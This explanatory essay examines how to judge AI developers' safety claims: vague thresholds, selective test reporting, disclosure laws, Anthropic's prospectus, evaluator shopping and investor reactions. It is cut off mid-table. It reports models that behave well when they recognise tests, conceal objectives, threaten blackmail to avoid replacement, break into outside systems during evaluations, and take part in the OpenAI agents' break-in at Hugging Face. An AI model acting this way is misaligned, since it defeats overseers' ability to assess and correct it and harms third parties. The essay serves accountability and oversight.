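In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework with specific capability thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues report that the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The change removed the standard that readers could have used to judge the model. It does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, since the first version was only a draft.

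Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds less precise. An earlier version of its framework described AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version refers to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which gives the company more room to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower marks than firm commitments. One or two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them.

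Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap comes from measures that some developers had already adopted in writing.

A low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly, because Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also judged a young industry by standards that other industries had developed over decades. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclosed this possible conflict of interest.

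To check whether a developer moved a threshold, a reader needs a copy of the framework dated before the test. The most reliable evidence is a numerical threshold that the developer published in advance, along with what it would do if the model exceeded that threshold.

### Words without a measure

Eight of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI set a more precise threshold for AI that improves itself, at progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

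In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below its threshold for high risk, or what results would have put it above. The statement may have been correct, but readers could not check it against the scores.

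A report can also give precise figures without a useful comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and on the other three the difference could have been within the margin of error. However, the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favoured Gemini.

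When a developer writes "no meaningful uplift", a reader can ask how much uplift it measured, compared with what, and how much would have counted as meaningful. An expert baseline is more useful than the previous model's score, since a model can improve only slightly on its predecessor and still pass a dangerous level.

### The best of several runs

A developer can also repeat a test and report the most reassuring result. Take a test that passes every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones. If an unsafe model takes it five times, with independent errors, the chance that it passes at least once is

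1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A reader who sees one pass and doesn't know about the other attempts will raise their estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 60% to 88%. The correct figure is 69%, because an unsafe model had five chances to pass. If the developer had published all five results, the reader would have learned much more, since an unsafe model passes all five only about once in 3,000 times.

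*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues of companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. The study concerned general ability, where a high score helps sales. In tests of dangerous capability, companies are tempted to publish the lowest score, although the highest is often better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Readers who expect selective reporting can allow for it. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) model a sender that privately runs as many tests as it can and shows whichever results it likes. The reader does not know how many tests it ran. They show that the sender can still do as well as if it had committed to one public test, provided that it can always run at least one test and that readers can respond to unexpected evidence in a way the sender dislikes.

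Suppose customers in the earlier example know that the developer will run a test five times and show them a pass if it gets one. The developer then has to choose a stricter test, one that an unsafe model passes only 9% of the time, so that its chance of passing at least once in five runs is about 37.5% (1 − 0.91⁵). Customers adopt the same 75 models as before. But a customer who thinks the developer ran this test only once will be 94% sure that the model is safe, when the correct figure is 80%.

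Selective reporting does the most harm to readers who do not expect it. Readers can check whether a report gives the number of runs, the full range of scores and any model variants that the developer tested but did not release. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the virology test, but OpenAI gave none for o3 and Anthropic gave none for Claude Opus 4.

### When the model recognises the test

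A developer can also mislead readers because it is itself mistaken. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason, but then behave differently in real use. The developer may believe the test result and report it honestly.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company also warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that may go unnoticed until after release.

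More testing does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 30% of unsafe models recognise every test and always pass, while the rest pass each test 20% of the time. The share of unsafe models that pass three tests is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ ≈ 31%

A developer that knows nothing about evaluation awareness would calculate that a model that passes three tests is more than 99% likely to be safe. The correct figure is 83%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would raise it by less than one percentage point. Penalties for misleading reports would not remove the error, because the developer believes its report is true.

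The developer decides how hard to look for signs that its model behaves better when it recognises a test. A reader can check whether the developer measured how often the model recognised tests, and whether the model behaved worse when it didn't recognise them. OpenAI reported such signs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reports of a model's behaviour after release are also useful evidence, especially when they come from someone other than the developer.

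### Questions for the reader

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that companies often test narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities. It suggests asking what the company claims, what it tested and whether the two match.

| Question | An informative answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers did the developer test for? | A list, with reasons for what it left out | "We tested extensively" |
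| What result would have changed its decision? | A number published before the test | A threshold that first appears with the result |
| Which model did it test? | The exact version, with and without safeguards | A score for a related model |
| How hard did the testers try? | Tools, attempts and scores at several levels of effort | One score with no account of the method |
| How many runs were there? | Every result, or the full range | A single favourable result |
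| Could the model tell that it was a test? | A measurement, and a comparison with real use | No mention of the problem |
| Who ran the test? | Names, interests and access to the model | "Independent experts" |

A developer can choose a lenient outside evaluator. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

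Readers can also compare a developer's documents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain if a model's card, usage policy and licence have to agree. Comparing them can expose a contradiction, but not a result that the developer left out of all three.

The answers help a reader to estimate how often an unsafe model would pass, which is usually the most important number missing from a report. If safe models always pass, the highest rate a reader can accept is

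odds of safety before the test ÷ odds of safety the reader requires

A customer who starts out 60% confident that a model is safe has odds of 1.5 to 1. A customer who requires 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, can accept a test that passes up to 37.5% of unsafe models. One who requires 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, can accept a test that passes only about 8%. If the developer's answers don't rule out a rate above the customer's limit, a pass is not enough reason to adopt the model.

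## Legal liability and outside checks

A developer's answers to those questions deserve more trust if a false answer would hurt the developer more than help it, or if someone else can check them.

### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the law's term for the most powerful models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. The report must include the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and a description of the part outside evaluators played. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that already puts this information in its system cards has complied.

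The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists that exception among the amendments that softened the bill. Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature.

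New York's RAISE Act, which the state can enforce from January 2027, is similar. It bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. Developers must also report a serious incident within 72 hours.

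The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the regulator misleading information.

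### What a falsehood costs

A penalty deters a false statement if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the false statement

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue would gain $50 million by understating a risk and has a one in five chance of being caught. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is $200,000, far less than the gain. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, and the expected penalty of $120 million would make it more profitable to tell the truth. The California law could still deter the developer if the state counted many statements as separate violations, or if a court's finding drove customers away.

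The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when the science is unsettled. It also makes an opinion such as "we judge the risk to be low" hard to punish, because a prosecutor has to show that the developer did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. A developer that ran one weak test would struggle to defend a broad assurance as reasonable, so the exception gives developers some reason to test properly before making one.

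A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies can avoid the penalty by not talking about catastrophic risk at all. The duty to publish reports partly addresses this objection, because a large developer must address catastrophic risk in its transparency report. But it can say less in interviews and blog posts, where no law requires it to discuss the risk.

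An early complaint under SB 53 depended on how a developer's framework was worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. When a developer writes its own commitments, vague wording makes them harder for readers to judge and for prosecutors to enforce.

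### What investors can sue over

American securities law carries much larger penalties. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. If a company sells $10 billion of shares and they lose 30% of their value when the truth comes out, it could owe up to $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

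A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the event's probability against its size. A 1% chance that a $1 trillion company becomes worthless is an expected loss of $10 billion, which is clearly material. But an investor can lose no more than the whole investment, so the calculation gives the same result whether a disaster ruins only the company or also kills a million people. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) makes this point about the whole disclosure system, which assumes that the worst outcome is financial.

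In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not commit fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule just by saying nothing, but it can by telling a half-truth, a statement that is true but misleading because of what it leaves out. A developer tells a half-truth if it tells investors that it tests every model for biological risk but omits that its latest model did badly. Under *Omnicare* (2015), even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can give rise to liability if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion.

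The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the agency found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, because most orders still needed human help. Three months later it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app company that had raised more than $42 million, alleging that contract workers completed purchases he had attributed to AI. In all of these cases the SEC accused the company or its founder of overstating what the technology could do, so they are much weaker evidence that it would pursue a developer for understating its technology's risks.

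Once a developer's shares trade publicly, investors may also sue over a misleading system card if they can show that it affected the share price. That added legal risk can make a system card more believable, even if its wording doesn't change.

### One company, two accounts

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus and its safety reports cover many of the same dangers, so readers can compare what the company says when it faces different penalties.

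The prospectus is blunter about weapons. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its statement that Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published the following month, concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The two statements are compatible, since CB-2 concerns novel weapons and the prospectus also covers known ones. But someone who read only the card's conclusion might be more reassured than Anthropic's lawyers thought was safe.

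The accounts of misalignment also differ in tone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Two months later, the company told investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds a more specific warning that Anthropic's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result.

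Much of this difference comes from the period each document covers. The risk report rates Anthropic's current systems, while a shareholder may hold the stock for decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, drew the same distinction in September. State of AI reports that he considered the risk from current models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

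The prospectus warns that progress in AI research could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to an Associated Press story in Mint. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect it. According to the November card, Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research, but this finding, too, covers only part of the concern.

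Press accounts differ on whether the prospectus's warning about blackmail covers past behavior. Mills reports a warning that AI models, including Anthropic's, have already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says the warning concerns future systems and does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Both may be right about different passages. Anthropic reported such behavior in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In a fictional test scenario, the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, doing so in 84% of runs of one version of the scenario.

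Federal appeals judges allowed suits against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 over risk factors that presented events that had already happened as mere possibilities. A prospectus that mentioned blackmail only as a future danger, after a system card had reported it, would be open to the same complaint. The earlier card therefore made it harder for the developer to play down the risk in the later filing.

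The safety reports are more useful than the prospectus for understanding how Anthropic reaches its judgements. In the prospectus, Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests. In one of its risk reports, it treats that problem as a possible objection to a numbered claim, that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, and examines it alongside the model's skill at sabotage and the faithfulness of its stated reasoning. Critics can challenge a single step of such an argument, but a risk factor gives them little to challenge because it states only that something could go wrong and hurt the business.

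Only the prospectus discusses who would pay for a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic warns that the losses could exceed what any insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is bad for investors but worse for everyone else, because it weakens the deterrent that liability is supposed to provide. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest.

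### Candour or legal protection

Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors may have told investors things that most companies would have hidden. The company's lawyers may also have listed every conceivable danger so that no shareholder could later complain of not having been warned.

The length of the section favours the second reading. Leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, and including it takes only a few sentences. Suppose an omission has a 1% chance of adding $500 million to the company's legal losses. Including the risk then saves an expected $5 million, whether or not anyone at the company is worried about it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second in Mills's comparison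 with 50,400 words to Anthropic's 69,800, though few people expect quantum computers to end humanity.

When lawyers list nearly every possible risk, a risk's presence on the list is weak evidence that it is serious. Suppose 20 of 100 possible risks are serious, and lawyers list all 20 and 90% of the other 80. The list then has 92 risks, and the chance that any one of them is serious is about 22%, compared with 20% for all possible risks. The section on whether Claude might be sentient, which refers to "digital slavery", shows how broad the lawyers' list is.

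But the prospectus omits some risks. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, compared it with the filing and found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and didn't mention the loss of human skills. His examples include a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. The omissions are mostly harms to people who don't own shares, which fits the law's disclosure requirements.

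Some of the filing is hard to explain as routine caution. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It wrote that users had already got around its safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, it also described the September 2025 campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. A company without such incidents would not claim to have had them, so these statements are much more informative than warnings about what could happen. Anthropic still had limited choice about including them, because it had already made some of these facts public and leaving them out would have been dangerous.

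State of AI predicted in September that Anthropic would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and legal liability. This was partly right, since Anthropic did tie its warnings to the business, but it also named existential risk explicitly and admitted that people inside the company shared the concern. Leaving that out would have been awkward because Hubinger's views were public.

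American courts often dismiss complaints about a forecast that came with a specific warning, but a generic warning gives little protection. A lawyer who wants to protect the company therefore has to be candid about the risks most likely to lead to lawsuits. Anthropic also told investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Because this gives the company a reason to speak less freely outside its investor disclosures, readers have reason to take the warnings it still makes there more seriously.

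The best approach for a reader is to ignore the page count and look for past-tense statements, figures, and anything that contradicts what the company tells customers. The warning about declining ability to measure alignment qualifies because Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety.

### Choosing one's evaluator

Lawsuits come after the harm, and a judge needs evidence that often only the developer has. An outside evaluator can look for problems before any harm occurs, but most developers choose their own evaluators, and that choice can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest.

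Economists studied this problem after the financial crisis of 2008, when many highly rated mortgage securities turned out to be worth little. The issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assumed that agencies make honest errors and that issuers collect several ratings and publish the best.

Suppose a model's true safety is 50 out of 100, and an evaluator is equally likely to report 40, 50 or 60. Someone who hires one evaluator gets 50 on average. Someone who hires three and publishes the highest score gets

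(1/27 × 40) + (7/27 × 50) + (19/27 × 60) ≈ 57

The published score is 7 points too high on average, even though no evaluator lied. If the evaluators' errors are 30 points instead of 10, the average published score rises to 70. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that this is why complex assets are the most vulnerable. When everyone agrees on what an asset is worth, a seller gains nothing by shopping for a better rating. Tests of whether an AI model is aligned leave much room for disagreement.

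Readers who assume a developer picked the best of three evaluations can subtract 7 points from the published score. But they will then also mark down an honest developer that hired only one evaluator, from 50 to 43, and that developer will have to shop for a favorable evaluation too. Readers need to know how many evaluators a developer approached, and they can't learn this from a report that names only the evaluator it quotes.

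*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) does not assume that rating agencies are honest. An agency in its model earns a fee only if the issuer buys its rating, so it is tempted to inflate the rating, but the risk of losing its reputation restrains it. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million for a favourable report and would lose $10 million of future business if someone exposed the report as too generous. It inflates the report whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. The model predicts more inflation in booms, when exposure is unlikely and more buyers take ratings at face value. It also suggests that competition among agencies can make matters worse, because a developer that dislikes one verdict can go to another evaluator.

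Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have less to gain from a fee, but they need access to a developer's models, and the developer may not invite them back. Paying evaluators in advance, whatever they find, would reduce the temptation to inflate safety results. Requiring developers to publish every evaluation would stop them from seeking several and publishing only the most favorable.

Government testers don't depend on developers for income. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, published its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra. But government testers in Britain and the United States have generally tested models with developers' consent, so a developer with something to hide can decline. The EU's AI Office has more power because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model and evaluate it.

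The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index without needing their consent, so they can't choose a more lenient assessor. In December 2025, its expert panel assessed eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI. The panel relied largely on public documents and the companies' survey answers, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more, which may or may not make its models safer. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so the evidence behind a grade matters as well as the grade itself.

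### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who can only send prompts to a finished model learns little about how a developer uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, usually in the developer's offices. Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and meat inspectors already work on site.

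METR made the first attempt at this kind of check in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that an insider can find what a report leaves out. Because only one person tested part of one system, it is little evidence of how many weaknesses remained.

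The second attempt followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. While OpenAI investigated its own agents, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company and reported separately.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own models, staff and infrastructure | Six days on site |
| Main limits | It was investigating itself | They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |
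| Subject | The incident and OpenAI's response | How the agents behaved |

The reports agree that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack before either report appeared. Readers therefore don't have to trust OpenAI on that point. METR also concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scoring them. The conclusion about their motive is less secure, because evaluators who cannot query a model cannot rerun the situation to see what changes its behaviour. There was also so much material that METR and Redwood had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

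Readers still depend mostly on OpenAI's account of how the containment failed, because METR and Redwood lacked direct access to the infrastructure data needed to check it. They could therefore confirm the embarrassing fact that was already public better than they could test OpenAI's explanation of it. OpenAI also had more to lose on this subject than on any other.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, Anthropic on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information from the reports but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether a deletion affected their conclusions. The evaluators would see anything they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse.

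These terms matter more than where the evaluators work. If the developer can stop publication, an embedded evaluator gives it another private result to publish or withhold. But developers have reason to be wary of on-site evaluators, who may come across trade secrets or find misconduct that a court could later order disclosed. The legal liability that makes a prospectus believable can thus make a developer less willing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle such findings, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

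### What an auditor would check

Lawmakers have been reluctant to make outside checks compulsory. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law left audits out. New York also dropped audits, along with whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

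Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the requirement to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

Such an audit can catch a developer that never ran a test it promised, but it is less likely to catch one that promised too little. For example, a developer that commits to 20 specific tests and runs 18 may fail its audit, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing and runs two may pass. The frameworks that SaferAI graded had a median score of 18%, so many developers could pass an audit against their own commitments without doing much.

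Developers hire their own auditors and can pick a lenient firm. An annual audit requirement doesn't prevent this, though it makes a bad audit harder to hide because a missing report would be noticed. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to a regulator and follow detailed standards that took decades to develop. AI auditors will need similar oversight and standards before people can put much trust in a clean audit.

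### When disclosure discourages testing

A duty to publish safety results can backfire if it discourages developers from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argued that companies test their products more when they are allowed to keep bad results to themselves. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of the information that companies have, but companies may collect less of it.

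In the earlier example where half of developers had results, a test was worth about 0.17 to a developer that cared only about appearances, because the developer could hide a bad score. Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every score, and readers trust that a silent developer has not tested. Readers then rate a silent developer at 0.5, the average for all developers. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so a test is worth nothing to a developer that cares only about appearances, and it will not run one that costs even 0.01.

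The argument is weaker if the developer has other reasons to test. Finding a fault before launch may save it from an accident, a lawsuit or a wave of cancelled contracts. If these savings are worth 0.15 and the test costs 0.10, the developer tests even though it has to publish the result. Liability can give it a reason to test, but if courts punish only companies that knew of a danger, ignorance is a defence and the developer has one more reason to avoid testing. Ignorance doesn't help if courts also punish companies that should have known. For harms that fall on strangers and exceed what the developer can pay, neither rule gives it enough reason to test.

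A duty to test closes the gap in principle, but unless someone can tell a serious test from a token one, a developer that fears a bad result will make a weak attempt to draw out the model's abilities, find nothing and publish that. The duty therefore has to cover which dangers the developer tests for and how hard it tries, and an outsider has to be able to check both.

SB 53 requires developers to publish the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so they still largely decide how much they publish. The EU code leaves them less control, since its signatories must let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. In Illinois, an auditor will be able to check that a developer ran the tests in its framework, but a developer worried about the results can include fewer tests in the framework.

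## How investors respond

Investors can punish a developer by selling its shares, without waiting for a law or an auditor. But a change in the share price does not always reflect what they think about a model's safety.

### Why a warning can raise a share price

Investors can learn from a safety report how capable a model is, how likely lawsuits and restrictions are, how soon the next product will arrive, and what managers do when safety conflicts with sales. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said the more immediate issue for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

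Suppose a developer announces that its new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. An investor might expect this ability to attract customers and add 8% to the company's value. The investor might also think that heavy restrictions, which would cut the value by 40%, have become 10 percentage points more likely. That is an expected loss of 4%. Extra safety work might delay the next model and reduce the value by 2%, while the managers' openness might add 1%. On these estimates, the share price should rise by 3%.

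| Effect on the company's value | The ability is news | Investors already knew of the ability | Restrictions become 30 points more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +8% | 0% | +8% |
| Lawsuits and restrictions | −4% | −4% | −12% |
| Next product | −2% | −2% | −2% |
| Managers' behaviour | +1% | +1% | +1% |
| Total | +3% | −5% | −5% |

Investors can respond differently to the same announcement. If they already knew from other tests what the model could do, they learn only about the trouble it may bring. The political climate can also affect their response. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported that the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections had added to investors' worries about tougher rules for AI.

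A warning can lower a company's share price even if investors expect the same profits, if it leads them to demand a higher return. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $125 to an investor who wants 8% a year, but only $100 to one who wants 10%. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, used transcripts of companies' conference calls to measure how much attention managers and analysts gave to AI. Shen argues that the opportunities in AI make a company resemble other fast-growing firms, whose investors accept lower returns, while uncertainty about regulation makes investors demand higher ones.

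### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. Chen (2026), a student thesis from NYU Shanghai, calls this the standard approach. The researcher first chooses an estimation window, often 100 or more trading days before the event, and measures how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the event is whatever this pattern does not explain:

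abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and β is how far the share moves for each 1% move in the market. If α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rises by 2%, the share should rise by 3%. If the share actually rises by 5%, its abnormal return is 2%.

The researcher then compares that 2% with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, a move of at least 2% would happen by chance on about one day in 20. If the standard deviation is 4%, a 2% move is unremarkable.

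Even a very large abnormal return does not show which news caused it. If the company announces good earnings on the day it publishes a system card, the return reflects both. Researchers call the earnings "confounding news". When they study many events, they can leave such days out or average over the events so that unrelated news tends to cancel out, but neither is possible with a single event.

### Chips and cybersecurity in September

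In September 2026, former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of that risk, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Daily Excelsior's *Could AI Safety Fears Slow the Progress of Wall Street’s Artificial Intelligence* reported that the overall market fell slightly when trading resumed after the weekend, with the Nasdaq Composite down 0.56%. An index of chipmakers fell by as much as 6%. Arm lost 10%, Micron 5%, AMD 4% and Nvidia 3%. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained more than 15% and 12% since the weekend.

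These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from one Indian newspaper and no major financial outlet has confirmed them. The phrase "as much as" also suggests that 6% was the largest drop during the day, not the loss at closing.

The pattern makes commercial sense because developers that slow down need fewer chips, while models that can break into computers give every company a reason to buy more protection. It does not show that investors feared extinction, since someone who thought the danger was imaginary but expected politicians to act on it would also have sold chip shares. Investors did not give up on AI in general either, since a fund holding seven of the largest technology companies was still up about 2% for the month.

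### How buyers received Anthropic's shares

Professional investors knew about Anthropic's warnings well before its shares went on sale. A draft prospectus that devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risk was circulating among them around the start of October. The Paypers (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on November 5, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion.

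The warnings were already in circulation when the estimate was at its highest, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for the later cuts. The wider market alone could explain the November cut. The midpoint of the estimated range fell by 14%, which is about what one would expect from shares that move twice as much as the index.

Investors ordered more than $500 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, about six times the $81 billion on offer, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70–78. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

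WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Amodei promised, at the ceremony that opened the day's trading, to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. The shares had not yet begun to trade, so buyers who paid $111.50 could already have heard him. His promise did not put them off, but it contained little new information, because he had been saying similar things since September. The first-day gain is also weak evidence of what buyers thought about safety, because companies of all kinds often price new shares below what buyers will pay.

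The shares then fell, and on November 24 they closed below the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* listed the risks that investors were watching, including slower data centre construction, insider sales and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. One fund manager thought the shares had been too expensive. Mint also mentioned public scrutiny of AI safety, but only after these commercial worries. If these press accounts are a fair guide, investors were thinking far more about costs and competition than about catastrophic risks from AI.

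### The rise on November 30

On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45, as WPXI reported. The company's market value grew by about $190 billion.

An ordinary event study cannot explain this rise because the shares had traded for only six earlier sessions. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the closing price for November 24, and finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026) gives the falls on that day and the day before. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) puts the gain on November 27 at roughly 11%. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from these numbers.

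| Session | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | First day |
| November 20 | About $89 | About −8.5% |
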